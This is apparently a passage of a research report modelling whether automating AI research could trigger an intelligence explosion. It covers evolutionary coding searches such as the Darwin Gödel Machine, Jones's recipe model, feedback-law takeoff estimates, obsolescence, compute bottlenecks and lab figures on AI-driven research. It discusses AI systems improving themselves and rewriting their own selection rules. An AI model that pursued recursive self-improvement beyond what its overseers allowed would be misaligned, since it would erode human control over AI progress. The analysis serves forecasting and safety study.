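The earlier models treat a retired design as a lost ingredient. In these searches, a program can disappear while its idea survives elsewhere.

The image networks are the clearest case. Each layout consists of 40 choices: 20 operations and the input for each. A copy changes at most one choice, so parent and child share at least 39. When the search removes the parent, it loses the trained weights, but nearly all of the layout survives if the parent had successful children. The layout is lost completely only if no descendants survive.

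Ideas can also survive in the language model that writes the programs, because it can write deleted code again. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four search systems, with 100 steps in each run. In the median run, about 30% of the lines of code that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. These lines typically returned just five steps after they were deleted. Some of them must be routine code or reversals of failed changes, so the result doesn't mean that 30% of all ideas return.

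Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 moments when a run reached a new best score and gave a language model the prompt from each moment ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. They conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible without reproducing the program.

I think this overstates the result. For example, if a breakthrough raised a score from 0.90 to 1.00, a new program scoring 0.76 would be worse than the one the search already had. The prompt also contained earlier programs, so the model did not have to recover the idea from memory alone.

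A search can also preserve a program's results. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve changes a program that looks for better bounds on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. Each new program starts from the best solution its parent found, so that solution remains useful after the parent is discarded.

The improvements found by the Darwin Gödel Machine still helped after a change of language model. Its best agent could view part of a file instead of the whole, and could try again after a failed attempt. Zhang and colleagues developed this agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they switched it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the initial agent with the same model.

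If ideas usually survive after the designs that used them are discarded, counting discarded designs overstates obsolescence, and the ceilings in the displacement models are too low. But an idea that survives only in a language model's memory may be of little use. When the Darwin Gödel Machine ran without an archive, the language model was the same, but the search made almost no progress because it lacked working code to return to.

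### Did improvement speed up?

None of these searches shows a sustained acceleration. The table gives the pace of each and a rough cost, calculated from the published totals.

| Search | Designs it can build on | Pace over the run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks | The latest 100 | Fast at first, then levelling off | 3.8 GPU-hours per network |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Every working agent | Still improving after step 56 of 80 | $540 per working agent |
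| AlphaEvolve, mathematical problems | The best of each kind | Large gains early, fine-tuning later | Thousands of proposals per problem |
| ASI-Arch | The top 50 | Successes at a nearly constant rate | 190 GPU-hours per successful design |
| Circle packing | The current champion | Not comparable: many separate records | $2.80 per record |

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains most networks. The two searches' GPU-hour figures are not directly comparable, because the image search accepts every network it trains, whereas ASI-Arch counts only designs that passed a test at a larger scale.

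Keeping an archive of older designs made each working agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine more expensive. With the archive, about 41 of 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code. Without it, only 26 could, at about $385 each. But the run with the archive gained 30 points on SWE-bench, at $730 per point, while the run without it gained 3 points, at $3,300 per point.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for better ways to manage a language model's memory. The search added about 12% of the proposed programs, or one in eight, to its archive.

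ASI-Arch's steady rate of success is less impressive than it looks, because a success had to beat a fixed standard rather than the best design so far. The count could keep rising even if the best design hardly improved. The displacement models also predict a constant rate when the usable stock has a ceiling. But a search that tests designs at a constant rate, each with the same chance of success, would also produce successes at a constant rate. ASI-Arch's processing capacity could therefore explain the result even if designs don't become obsolete with age.

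In the 121 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best score usually jumped and then stayed flat. The median run reached its best score about three-quarters of the way through on mathematical problems, and about halfway through on problems from programming contests. The best program was typically only four to six changes away from the initial one, so most of the 100 steps contributed nothing to it. On the mathematical problems, late progress often came just from better numerical settings. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of runs and tuned these settings in each with 24 tests. Thirteen of the tuned programs matched or beat the final result of their run.

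Fixed benchmarks make a slowdown more likely, because an agent can't solve more than 100% of its tasks and a packing can't be better than the best possible one. A research field can move on to new problems when it has nearly solved the old ones, but none of these searches could. The image search couldn't invent new operations either, since all its networks were built from the same eight.

The runs are also too short to detect slow ageing. In the earlier example, each new design displaces 0.05% of the usable stock, so 80 new designs would displace only about 4% of it. An archive ageing at this rate would look permanent in an experiment as short as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, even though the ageing would eventually prevent an explosion.

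People also wrote the rules that decide what each search keeps. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its agents but not its archive or its way of choosing parents. Its successor in *Hyperagents* (2026) can also change how it proposes and makes modifications. A search that could also rewrite its rules for what to keep might learn to discard lucky results and keep useful failures, which none of these fixed rules does reliably.

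## Do more combinations make AI more capable?

An explosion in the number of designs would not necessarily cause an explosion in AI capability. Most possible designs are bad and people want the best one available, so a field could produce a million new designs in a week and still have nothing better to use. The effect on capability depends on how fast the best design improves as researchers try more of them.

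### The best of many draws

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) treats each combination of ideas as a recipe whose quality is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Only the best recipe found so far counts, so in this model it doesn't matter if most possible recipes are bad. The economist George Akerlof is said to have raised that possibility, asking whether most of them aren't like "chicken ice cream".

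Suppose researchers have tested K recipes and the best has quality Z_K. Let F̄(x) be the chance that a new recipe has a quality of at least x. Jones proves that, for any number m of zero or more, as K grows

Pr[K × F̄(Z_K) ≥ m] → e^(−m)

The chance that the next recipe beats the best so far is about 1/K, times a random factor that averages 1. Jones calls this factor "luck relative to trend" in the 2021 draft of the paper. The factor, K × F̄(Z_K), is at least m only if all K recipes fell below the top m/K of the distribution. The chance of that is (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows.

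The theorem holds for almost any continuous distribution. After a million tests, the next recipe has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of setting a record, and another million tests produce about 0.7 new records on average. The distribution determines only how large each improvement is.

If recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, the chance that a recipe reaches quality x is e^(−x), and each record beats the last by one unit on average. The quality of the best of K recipes grows very slowly, as ln K, so doubling the number of tests adds about 0.7 units, however many tests came before.

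### Pairs or every possible subset

The next table, calculated for this report rather than taken from the paper, applies this to a field that tests every combination of its designs. The third column allows only pairs, while the last allows combinations of any size, so N designs give 2^N recipes.

| Designs (N) | Possible pairs | Quality of the best pair | Quality of the best subset |
|---|---|---|---|
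| 1,000 | 499,500 | 13 | 693 |
| 1 million | 500 billion | 27 | 693,000 |
| 1 billion | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 41 | 693 million |
| 1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 55 | 693 billion |

When designs are combined in pairs, increasing their number from a million to a trillion only doubles the quality of the best one. In the pairwise model from the first section, the stock takes almost all of the ten years before the explosion to grow from 1,000 designs to a billion, and the best design gets only about three times better in that time. Its quality becomes infinite only at the explosion.

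If every subset counts as a possible combination, the best design improves in proportion to N, because the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N. The quality of the best design would therefore explode if the number of designs did.

Jones uses this second case to explain ordinary economic growth. Here N is the number of ingredients whose recipes researchers have evaluated. If N grows exponentially, the quality of the best recipe grows exponentially at the same rate. N keeps growing exponentially only because the number of researchers does. The number of recipes grows far faster than exponentially, but nearly all of that growth offsets the rarity of better recipes.

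N ingredients can be combined into 2^N recipes, which seems too many for researchers to evaluate. With 1,000 ingredients, the number has 302 digits. Jones replies that people can dismiss most bad combinations almost immediately, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves, and that only the good ones take time. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so it brings only about 0.7 records (recipes better than all earlier ones) on average. This defence is reasonable if researchers can recognise a bad recipe without testing it, but in AI research they often can't, because clashes between components are hard to foresee.

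### How heavy is the tail?

An exponential distribution has a thin tail, so very good recipes are extremely rare. Adding designs helps much more when the tail is heavier. The third column below was calculated for this report, and the rest follows Jones.

| Distribution of quality | The best of K recipes grows roughly as | Gain from a million to a trillion designs, pairs only | All subsets, with N growing exponentially |
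|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | ln(ln K) | 1.2 times | Linear growth |
| Normal | √(ln K) | 1.5 times | Exponential, at half the growth rate of N |
| Exponential | ln K | 2 times | Exponential, at the growth rate of N |
| Lognormal | e^√(2 ln K) | 24 times | Faster than exponential |
| Pareto, where the chance of reaching x falls as 1/x² | √K | 1 million times | Faster than exponential |

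In the Pareto case, even combining designs in pairs is enough to turn an explosion in the number of designs into an explosion in quality. N designs give roughly N² pairs, and quality grows with the square root of the number of pairs, so it grows in proportion to N.

The choice of scale also matters. Jones points out that if the logarithm of quality has an exponential distribution, quality itself has a Pareto distribution. Suppose each unit in the first table halves the computing power needed to reach a given result. Going from 27 to 55 units would then cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 200 million, which would be fast progress. So we need to know both whether good designs are rare and whether a typical improvement adds a fixed amount to capability or multiplies it.

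Jones uses patent counts to judge whether the tail is Pareto or thin. If the tail is Pareto, each record is a proportional improvement, so a constant number of records per year gives exponential growth. This seemed to fit the United States, whose inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. If the tail is thin, improvements are small, and their number has to keep rising to sustain exponential growth. Jones argues that data from a longer period favour thin tails. The annual number of "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers identified from patent texts, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, while income per person grew at a fairly steady rate.

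However, the fit is loose. Breakthrough patents were roughly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002, with no matching jump in economic growth. The evidence also covers the whole economy, and AI designs could have a heavier tail than inventions in general.

### Choosing what to test

If researchers can't test everything, the choice of what to test becomes important. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, model AI as a tool for making that choice. Writing N for the stock of ideas and L for the number of researchers, their main equation is, in slightly simplified form,

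dN/dt = βL × (2^(θN^φ) − 1)/θ

A single researcher can reach only N^φ of the ideas, where φ (phi) is between 0 and 1, and those ideas form 2^(N^φ) combinations. The parameter θ (theta) measures how well researchers cope with that many combinations, and β (beta) scales the rate of discovery. As θ approaches zero, the last factor becomes 0.69 × N^φ, so the rate of discovery rises only in proportion to the number of ideas a researcher can reach. The table gives that factor for φ = ½, calculated from the equation.

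| Stock of ideas | Ideas one researcher can reach | θ close to 0 | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 69 | 100 | 10,230 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 693 | 102,300 | about 10³¹ |

AI can affect growth in this model in three ways. Better search engines raise φ, which permanently raises the long-run growth rate. A higher β speeds up growth only for a while. A higher θ can speed it up enormously, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls back to zero as the stock of ideas grows, because complexity eventually overwhelms any tool.

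That assumption is all that prevents an explosion. If θ stayed at any fixed positive value, however small, the growth rate would eventually rise without limit. By the integral test used earlier for displacement ageing, the number of ideas would become infinite at a finite date. The economists say they rule this out because unbounded growth would make the model break down. They repeat the point in a 2026 chapter, which has the same title, *AI in Science*, as the survey by Codreanu and colleagues. In the chapter, they call it "trivial" to produce explosive growth in models of this kind and consider only changes in a steady growth rate. Their models therefore aren't evidence that an explosion won't happen.

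Still, a θ close to zero describes researchers who vary one component of a working combination at a time, as many AI researchers do. A positive θ would mean that AI lets them search a larger share of all the combinations.

### Better guesses and more draws

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), the same economists object that Jones's approach "depends on exhaustive evaluation" of a potentially vast set of possibilities. Their alternative starts from a fixed set of 2^N combinations. A predictive model, which can be a person's intuition or an AI system, gives each combination a probability of success. Researchers test the most promising one first and work down the list until they succeed or the next test would cost more than it is worth. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the probabilities in order, the chance of success within z tests is

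1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_z)

For example, suppose a laboratory can run ten tests, and its predictions are poor enough that each test has a 1% chance of success. It then has about a 10% chance of at least one success, and doubling the number of tests raises this to 18%. If better predictions let it choose ten candidates that each have a 20% chance, the figure rises to 89%, and the laboratory needs only four or five tests on average if it stops at the first success. With a 1% chance per test, it would need about 222 tests to reach 89%. These figures are illustrative and don't come from the paper.

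Better prediction helps researchers find good combinations sooner, but even with perfect prediction they can do no better than the best combination in the existing set. New ingredients add combinations, some of which may be better than any in that set. In a field with few good combinations left to find, AI that only improves prediction would bring a burst of progress followed by a slowdown.

The 2026 chapter divides research into four stages (generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing the designs) and multiplies their productivities. If each test has a 5% chance of success, researchers need 20 tests on average to get one success, and doubling that chance has the same effect as doubling the number of tests per year. In Oettl's (2026) slides, *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, software is an exception to the usual physical limits because its testing is also digital,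 so AI can repeat the whole cycle without a laboratory.

According to the slides, a bottleneck at any stage holds back the whole process. But their formula multiplies the stages' productivities, so a tenfold improvement in one stage always raises output tenfold. A bottleneck such as a fixed number of tests per year would limit progress more than the formula implies once nearly every test succeeded.

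### Does recombination crowd out new ingredients?

If researchers can get results by rearranging old ingredients, they may stop looking for new ones. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) examines this in 13,786 anti-allergic drugs that 310 firms patented or developed between 1990 and 2010. Drugs are a good test case because chemists can split a molecule into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how it behaves in the body. Teng treats the 1,044 groups in the data as ingredients. A drug is novel if it contains a group that no earlier drug in the data had, and a recombination if it contains only known groups in a combination new to the firm.

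Over the whole period, 79% of the drugs were recombinations and 13% were novel. The rest reused a combination the firm already had. The novel share fell from 20% in 1990 to 8% in 2010, while the share of recombinations rose from 68% to 82%. The total stayed at roughly 650 drugs a year. Some recombinations were new only to the firm. Counting only those new to the whole market, the share of recombinations is 65%.

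Teng concludes that recombination sustains progress. In a model fitted to these data, removing recombination cuts growth by 80% in the short run and to zero in the long run. Subsidies for recombination raise growth permanently in the model, while subsidies for novel drugs raise it only temporarily. The long-run result depends heavily on the assumption that a firm looking for a new ingredient increasingly finds one that another firm already has. The fall in new groups supports that assumption, but twenty years of data on one kind of drug can't establish that it holds indefinitely.

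Progress can also slow while the number of drugs holds steady, if the average drug becomes less valuable. This may have happened as the share of novel drugs fell. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, the novel ones brought larger stock-market gains when patented and received more citations.

The data look very unlike the pairwise model. Known functional groups kept accumulating, so the number of possible combinations rose, yet firms produced no more drugs per year. Firms that had used 1% more groups patented about 1.07% more new drugs in the following five years. If output depended on the number of pairs, we might expect a figure closer to 2%. Large firms differ from small ones in many other ways, which limits what this comparison can show, but the result is consistent with extra ingredients helping roughly in proportion to their number.

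### Old products, old ingredients and near-duplicates

A design can be obsolete as a product and still be useful as an ingredient. Nobody would now choose the original 2017 transformer to translate a document, but its main components are in most large language models. In Jones's model, each new best recipe makes the previous best useless as a product, but no ingredient ever drops out. Jones also cites a finding by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas that more than 80% of all technologies ever developed still go into new patents. The technologies counted are broad patent categories, so this is weak evidence about particular designs, but it suggests that ingredients last much longer than products.

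The ageing kernel can stop an explosion only through the loss of ingredients, but rapid replacement of products can still affect research by changing its financial rewards. In the *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) model, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, but it also speeds up the replacement of products, which shortens the monopoly that rewards a radical invention.

Obsolescence may reduce the quality of the best design less than it reduces the number of possible combinations. If a field has produced a million designs but has only ever had 2,000 usable at a time, each new design can pair with about 2,000 others, so researchers have tested about 2 billion pairs instead of 500 billion. With the exponential distribution, the best pair has a quality of 21 instead of 27, a loss of about a fifth, even though 99.8% of the designs are no longer usable. If researchers could combine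 and test subsets of any size, however, the best would have a quality of about 1,400 instead of 693,000. Obsolescence therefore reduces capability most in the case where more designs would help most. Both results are calculations for this report.

Near-duplicates reduce quality in a similar way. If a million designs consist of 1,000 kinds with 1,000 almost identical versions of each, only about 500,000 pairs really differ. The best pair then has a quality of about 13, as it would with only 1,000 designs. Many of the models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned or compressed copies of others, so a count of them greatly overstates the number of independent draws. Jones assumes independent draws and leaves similar recipes to later work, though the results probably still hold if only closely related recipes resemble each other.

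Similarity has one advantage. An AI system can use past tests to predict what to try next only if a design's quality reveals something about similar designs. A field full of near-duplicates may therefore be easy to search but have little left to find. AI could also push research towards near-duplicates. Oettl cites Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%.

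## Could AI research still take off, and would obsolescence stop it?

Most models of an AI takeoff track the quality of AI software, written A, rather than the number of designs. A rises when AI systems become more capable or cheaper to train and run. Because A measures improvement directly, these models don't need an estimate of how much each new design adds. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use such a model in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to argue that AI could soon compress years of its own progress into months. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

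### The feedback law

Their equation comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) gives the returns to labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed workforce improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the workforce adds the same amount of improvement every year, so the percentage falls as the software improves.

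While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, AI systems are the researchers, and software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of them on the same chips. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = cA^(1+e), with e = λ − β

where c is a constant and e is just a label, not the number 2.718. Growth explodes if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. (In the first section, r was Ord's name for the whole exponent, which is 1 + λ − β here.)

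Chan and colleagues use central values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.39. The field needs about 65% more research labour to keep the same percentage growth while A doubles. But doubling A supplies 100% more, so growth speeds up. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

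Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million expert researchers, if expert-level systems need as much computing power as current ones.

With β so close to 1, the factor A^(1−β) hardly changes as A grows, so existing software has almost no effect on how hard the next improvement is to find. The explosion comes entirely from the growing workforce, whereas in the pairwise model it came from the growing number of designs to combine. A takeoff therefore doesn't require recombination to become more productive. Recombination may still help researchers find improvements, if the loss of the easiest improvements cancels the benefit of having more designs to combine.

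### How large is r?

Chan and colleagues took their values from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which compares past progress in three areas of AI with growth in the number of researchers. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a new estimate and lists earlier ones, including those by Davidson and Houlden and by Erdil and colleagues.

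| What improved | Estimate by | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

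Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below it.

These estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly during the period they cover, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from more computing power, which would make r too high. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big models and much smaller ones in small models. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill's measure of research labour, the number of people who published in a field, is also a rough proxy.

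The value of 1.40 for λ looks suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most models of this kind assume that λ can't exceed 1. A likely explanation is that computing power grew alongside the workforce, so the estimated effect of labour includes the effect of computing power.

Whether growth explodes depends only on r, the ratio of λ to β, but how soon it explodes depends on both values. The times below, calculated for this report, assume a starting pace that would double A every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. With the central values, the explosion comes after 16.7 months. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged but delays the explosion to 33 months. With r at 1.07 and β at 1.01, it takes more than seven years.

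### Adding obsolescence

None of these models includes obsolescence. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention in a footnote that algorithms that work well in a small model may work badly in a large one, so software could lose quality as companies scale up. They leave this loss out of their equations. This report adds it, and any results without a named source are the report's own.

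Suppose first that software loses a fixed share δ of its quality per year, which is calendar ageing:

dA/dt = cA^(1+e) − δA

If A₀ is the initial quality, the explosion survives as long as cA₀^e, the initial growth rate before losses, is above δ. It then comes at

t* = −(1/(eδ)) ln(1 − δ/(cA₀^e))

For e = 1, this is the earlier formula for pairs of designs that expire with time. The table uses the central values and the same starting pace as before.

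| Time for software to lose half its quality | Explosion |
|---|---|
| No loss | 16.7 months |
| 45 months | 17.5 months |
| 18 months | 19.2 months |
| 9 months | 23.1 months |
| 5 months | 42.6 months |
| 4.5 months or less | never |

Ageing would prevent the explosion only if it halved the quality of software as fast as research now doubles it. That seems far too fast, given that the median reference in machine-learning papers was four years old in 2022. Whitfill and Wu's reason for this loss of quality might also weaken during a takeoff driven by software alone, because companies would be scaling up their computing power more slowly.

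Losses could make the explosion come sooner. The 4.5-month doubling time was observed, so it probably already includes any losses. If software loses half its quality every 18 months and still doubles in 4.5, research must be producing gains faster than the observed doubling time suggests. The losses matter less as progress accelerates, so the explosion would come after 14.9 months, compared with 16.7 months without losses.

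Displacement ageing is a greater threat to a takeoff, but only if the losses take a *growing* share of the gains. If making earlier work obsolete cancels half the gain from every improvement, progress is half as fast and the explosion still comes, at 33 months. If the surviving share of each gain instead falls in proportion to A^(−η), where η (eta) is positive, the exponent in the feedback law drops from 1 + e to 1 + e − η, and there is no finite-time explosion once η reaches e. With the central values, the surviving share would have to fall by about 24% each time A doubles to prevent the explosion.

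Obsolescence can also take up labour, if researchers have to keep replacing or adapting old designs. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates what happens when a share of the automated workforce does something other than improve AI. The calculation is meant for safety research and similar work, but the same mathematics applies to maintenance. A constant share only delays the explosion. With the central values, a growing share turns the explosion into exponential growth if it reaches 47% when software is ten times as good as today and 85% when it is a thousand times as good.

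However, the measured value of β probably already includes displacement. When a new training method replaces an old one, only the difference between them appears in the data. If a growing part of each advance merely replaces earlier advances, progress per researcher falls, and this fall is counted in β as ideas getting harder to find. Subtracting η from an exponent based on that β would count displacement twice. Displacement can lower r below the estimates only if it becomes stronger in future than it was in the data.

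Calendar ageing does not bias r in this way. If software quality and research labour both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of labour, whatever fixed share of quality ageing removes each year.

### Compute that researchers can't replace

AI researchers need computing power, or compute, to run experiments. If more researchers have to share the same chips, they may spend most of their time waiting. Whether this stops an explosion depends on how easily they can make up for the missing compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones.

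Whitfill and Wu measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that companies use about 20% more compute per researcher when wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute. The table restates their conditions for an explosion in terms of λ and β. The last column was calculated for this report.

| Elasticity of substitution | An explosion requires | With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 |
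|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | Explosion |
| Exactly 1, with compute having a weight of γ in research | (1 − γ)λ > β | Explosion only if γ is below 28% |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so that ideas get easier to find | No explosion |

An elasticity below 1 caps research effort. For example, if it is 0.5 and compute and labour start out equally important, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can only double research effort. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible because it would make an explosion possible even with a fixed number of human researchers.

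They estimated the elasticity from 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got two opposite answers. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee, which implies an elasticity of 2.58. But perhaps researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models, which have grown enormously. Counting these large experiments instead of raw compute gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is effectively zero.

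Neither figure deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so the second estimate is weak evidence about what happens when it does. The first estimate fell to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

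The disagreement is over whether small experiments can predict what works in large models. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that such a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, the predictions would have to keep getting better as models grow.

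### What happens to Weitzman's limit when AI does the testing

In Weitzman's model, the cost of testing ideas limits growth to an exponential rate. A calculation for this report suggests that this limit would often remain even if AI did the testing.

Suppose that every new design takes the same amount of processing to find, and that processing capacity is proportional to A. The number of new designs per year is then also proportional to A. If each design adds the same amount to A, growth is exponential, as in Weitzman's economy. Automation may greatly increase the growth rate, but it does not cause a finite-time explosion.

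An explosion requires each new design to add more to A when A is already large. If each one adds an amount proportional to A^(1−β), the result is

dA/dt proportional to A^(2−β)

This is the feedback law with λ = 1, and it explodes if β is below 1. For example, if every design makes AI researchers 1% more efficient, β is 0 and the explosion is as strong as in the pairwise model. Weitzman's exponential growth is the boundary case, β = 1.

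All this assumes that processing consists of thinking, coding and other work that AI can do. But some processing consists of experiments, which also need chips. Better software reduces the compute those experiments need, but it also lets companies train more powerful models with the same chips. If each test has to match the size of the latest model, the number of tests stays the same, and Weitzman's limit applies again because the supply of compute is fixed.

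### The time round the loop

The feedback law also assumes that an improvement adds to the research workforce immediately. In practice, developers must first train and deploy the better model, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more.

Ord shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into that time. If each round takes half as long as the one before, they fit, because together they take only twice as long as the first round. But if the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time has no limit, and growth can't become infinite at any finite date, however large the gain per round. When infinitely many rounds do fit, a small fixed gain in each is enough for an explosion.

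Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. Rewriting the tools around a model may take seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and improving them repeatedly would soon stop helping. If rounds eventually reach a minimum length and each one improves AI by a constant percentage, growth speeds up for a while and then continues exponentially at a higher, steady rate. With a gain of 20% per round, for example, shortening the rounds from six months to one month would raise annual growth from 44% to almost 800%.

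Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the feedback law, so that AI researchers always run on older software. Any fixed delay keeps A from becoming infinite in finite time, as the yearly steps do in the pairwise model, but A still grows extraordinarily fast. With the central values and a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that is 100 times as good as at the start would become 10,000 times as good in that time, and 100 million times as good after another 6.4 months. A minimum loop length therefore rules out a singularity, but it rules out a takeoff only if each round's gain is also modest.

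### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The feedback law treats many weak researchers as equal to a few brilliant ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer-science students could do the work of one of the field's best researchers, and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

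Tadepalli proves that an explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. With Tadepalli's preferred value for how well research tasks can substitute for each other, AI that does half of all tasks can raise output to at most about six times what people would achieve alone, even if AI labour is free and unlimited. If AI does 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370 times. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

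Each kind of progress has its own r, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at the leading companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. This gives returns of 1.07, barely above 1.

Tadepalli estimates capability using the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled roughly every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that AI could not yet do. After removing the part of this trend that comes from extra compute, Tadepalli gets returns of 3.45.

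Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are rough and the model omits the compute used for experiments. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, which is a more reliable finding. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

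These results leave more room for obsolescence to matter. Efficiency returns are estimated at 1.07, so a reduction of about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model. Displacement wouldn't have to be very strong to do that, provided the data don't already reflect it. But the estimate ranges from 0.45 to 2.52, so an effect that small would be impossible to detect.

### Has AI sped up AI research so far?

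The companies have published several figures on how much research their systems do. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time staff spend on it, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated each one. By this measure, Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year.

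According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers were using coding agents more and giving them more complex tasks. By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday, though an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. OpenAI also said that human steering was still important and that extra compute made the figures harder to interpret.

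The most direct evidence on the speed of progress, which none of these figures measures, comes from METR, which examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to the website Globaia's description of the findings, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mainly through the help it gives human researchers. METR had not yet seen AI make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

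Tadepalli's model would allow roughly a doubling. If AI could do 26% of research tasks and people did the rest, research output could rise to at most about 2.2 times what people would achieve alone. This comparison is not from the paper, and it is loose because Anthropic's figure leaves out work in which AI only assists.

Heavy use of AI doesn't necessarily speed up progress. Chan and colleagues report that Google uses AI to some degree in almost all its coding, technical design and search for research ideas. But if ideas are getting harder to find, AI could do a growing amount of research and still only keep progress at its old pace.

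In an interview published in November 2026, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and company leaders have reasons to present their technology as powerful.

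Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to grow almost twice as fast around April 2024. This happened before AI did much research, and roughly when models trained to reason at length arrived. Someone who saw only the index could have mistaken the acceleration for the start of a takeoff.

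A real explosion could also take a long time to recognise. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer with far better information than real observers have, who sees every improvement as it happens, knows the initial pace and accepts a 5% chance of error. If each improvement makes software 1% better, the observer needs 130 of them to distinguish an explosion from steady growth, which takes under seven months and leaves about ten months before the explosion. If each improvement doubles the quality of software, the observer needs only nine, but they take 17 months and leave less than two months.

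### The case for a takeoff and the case against

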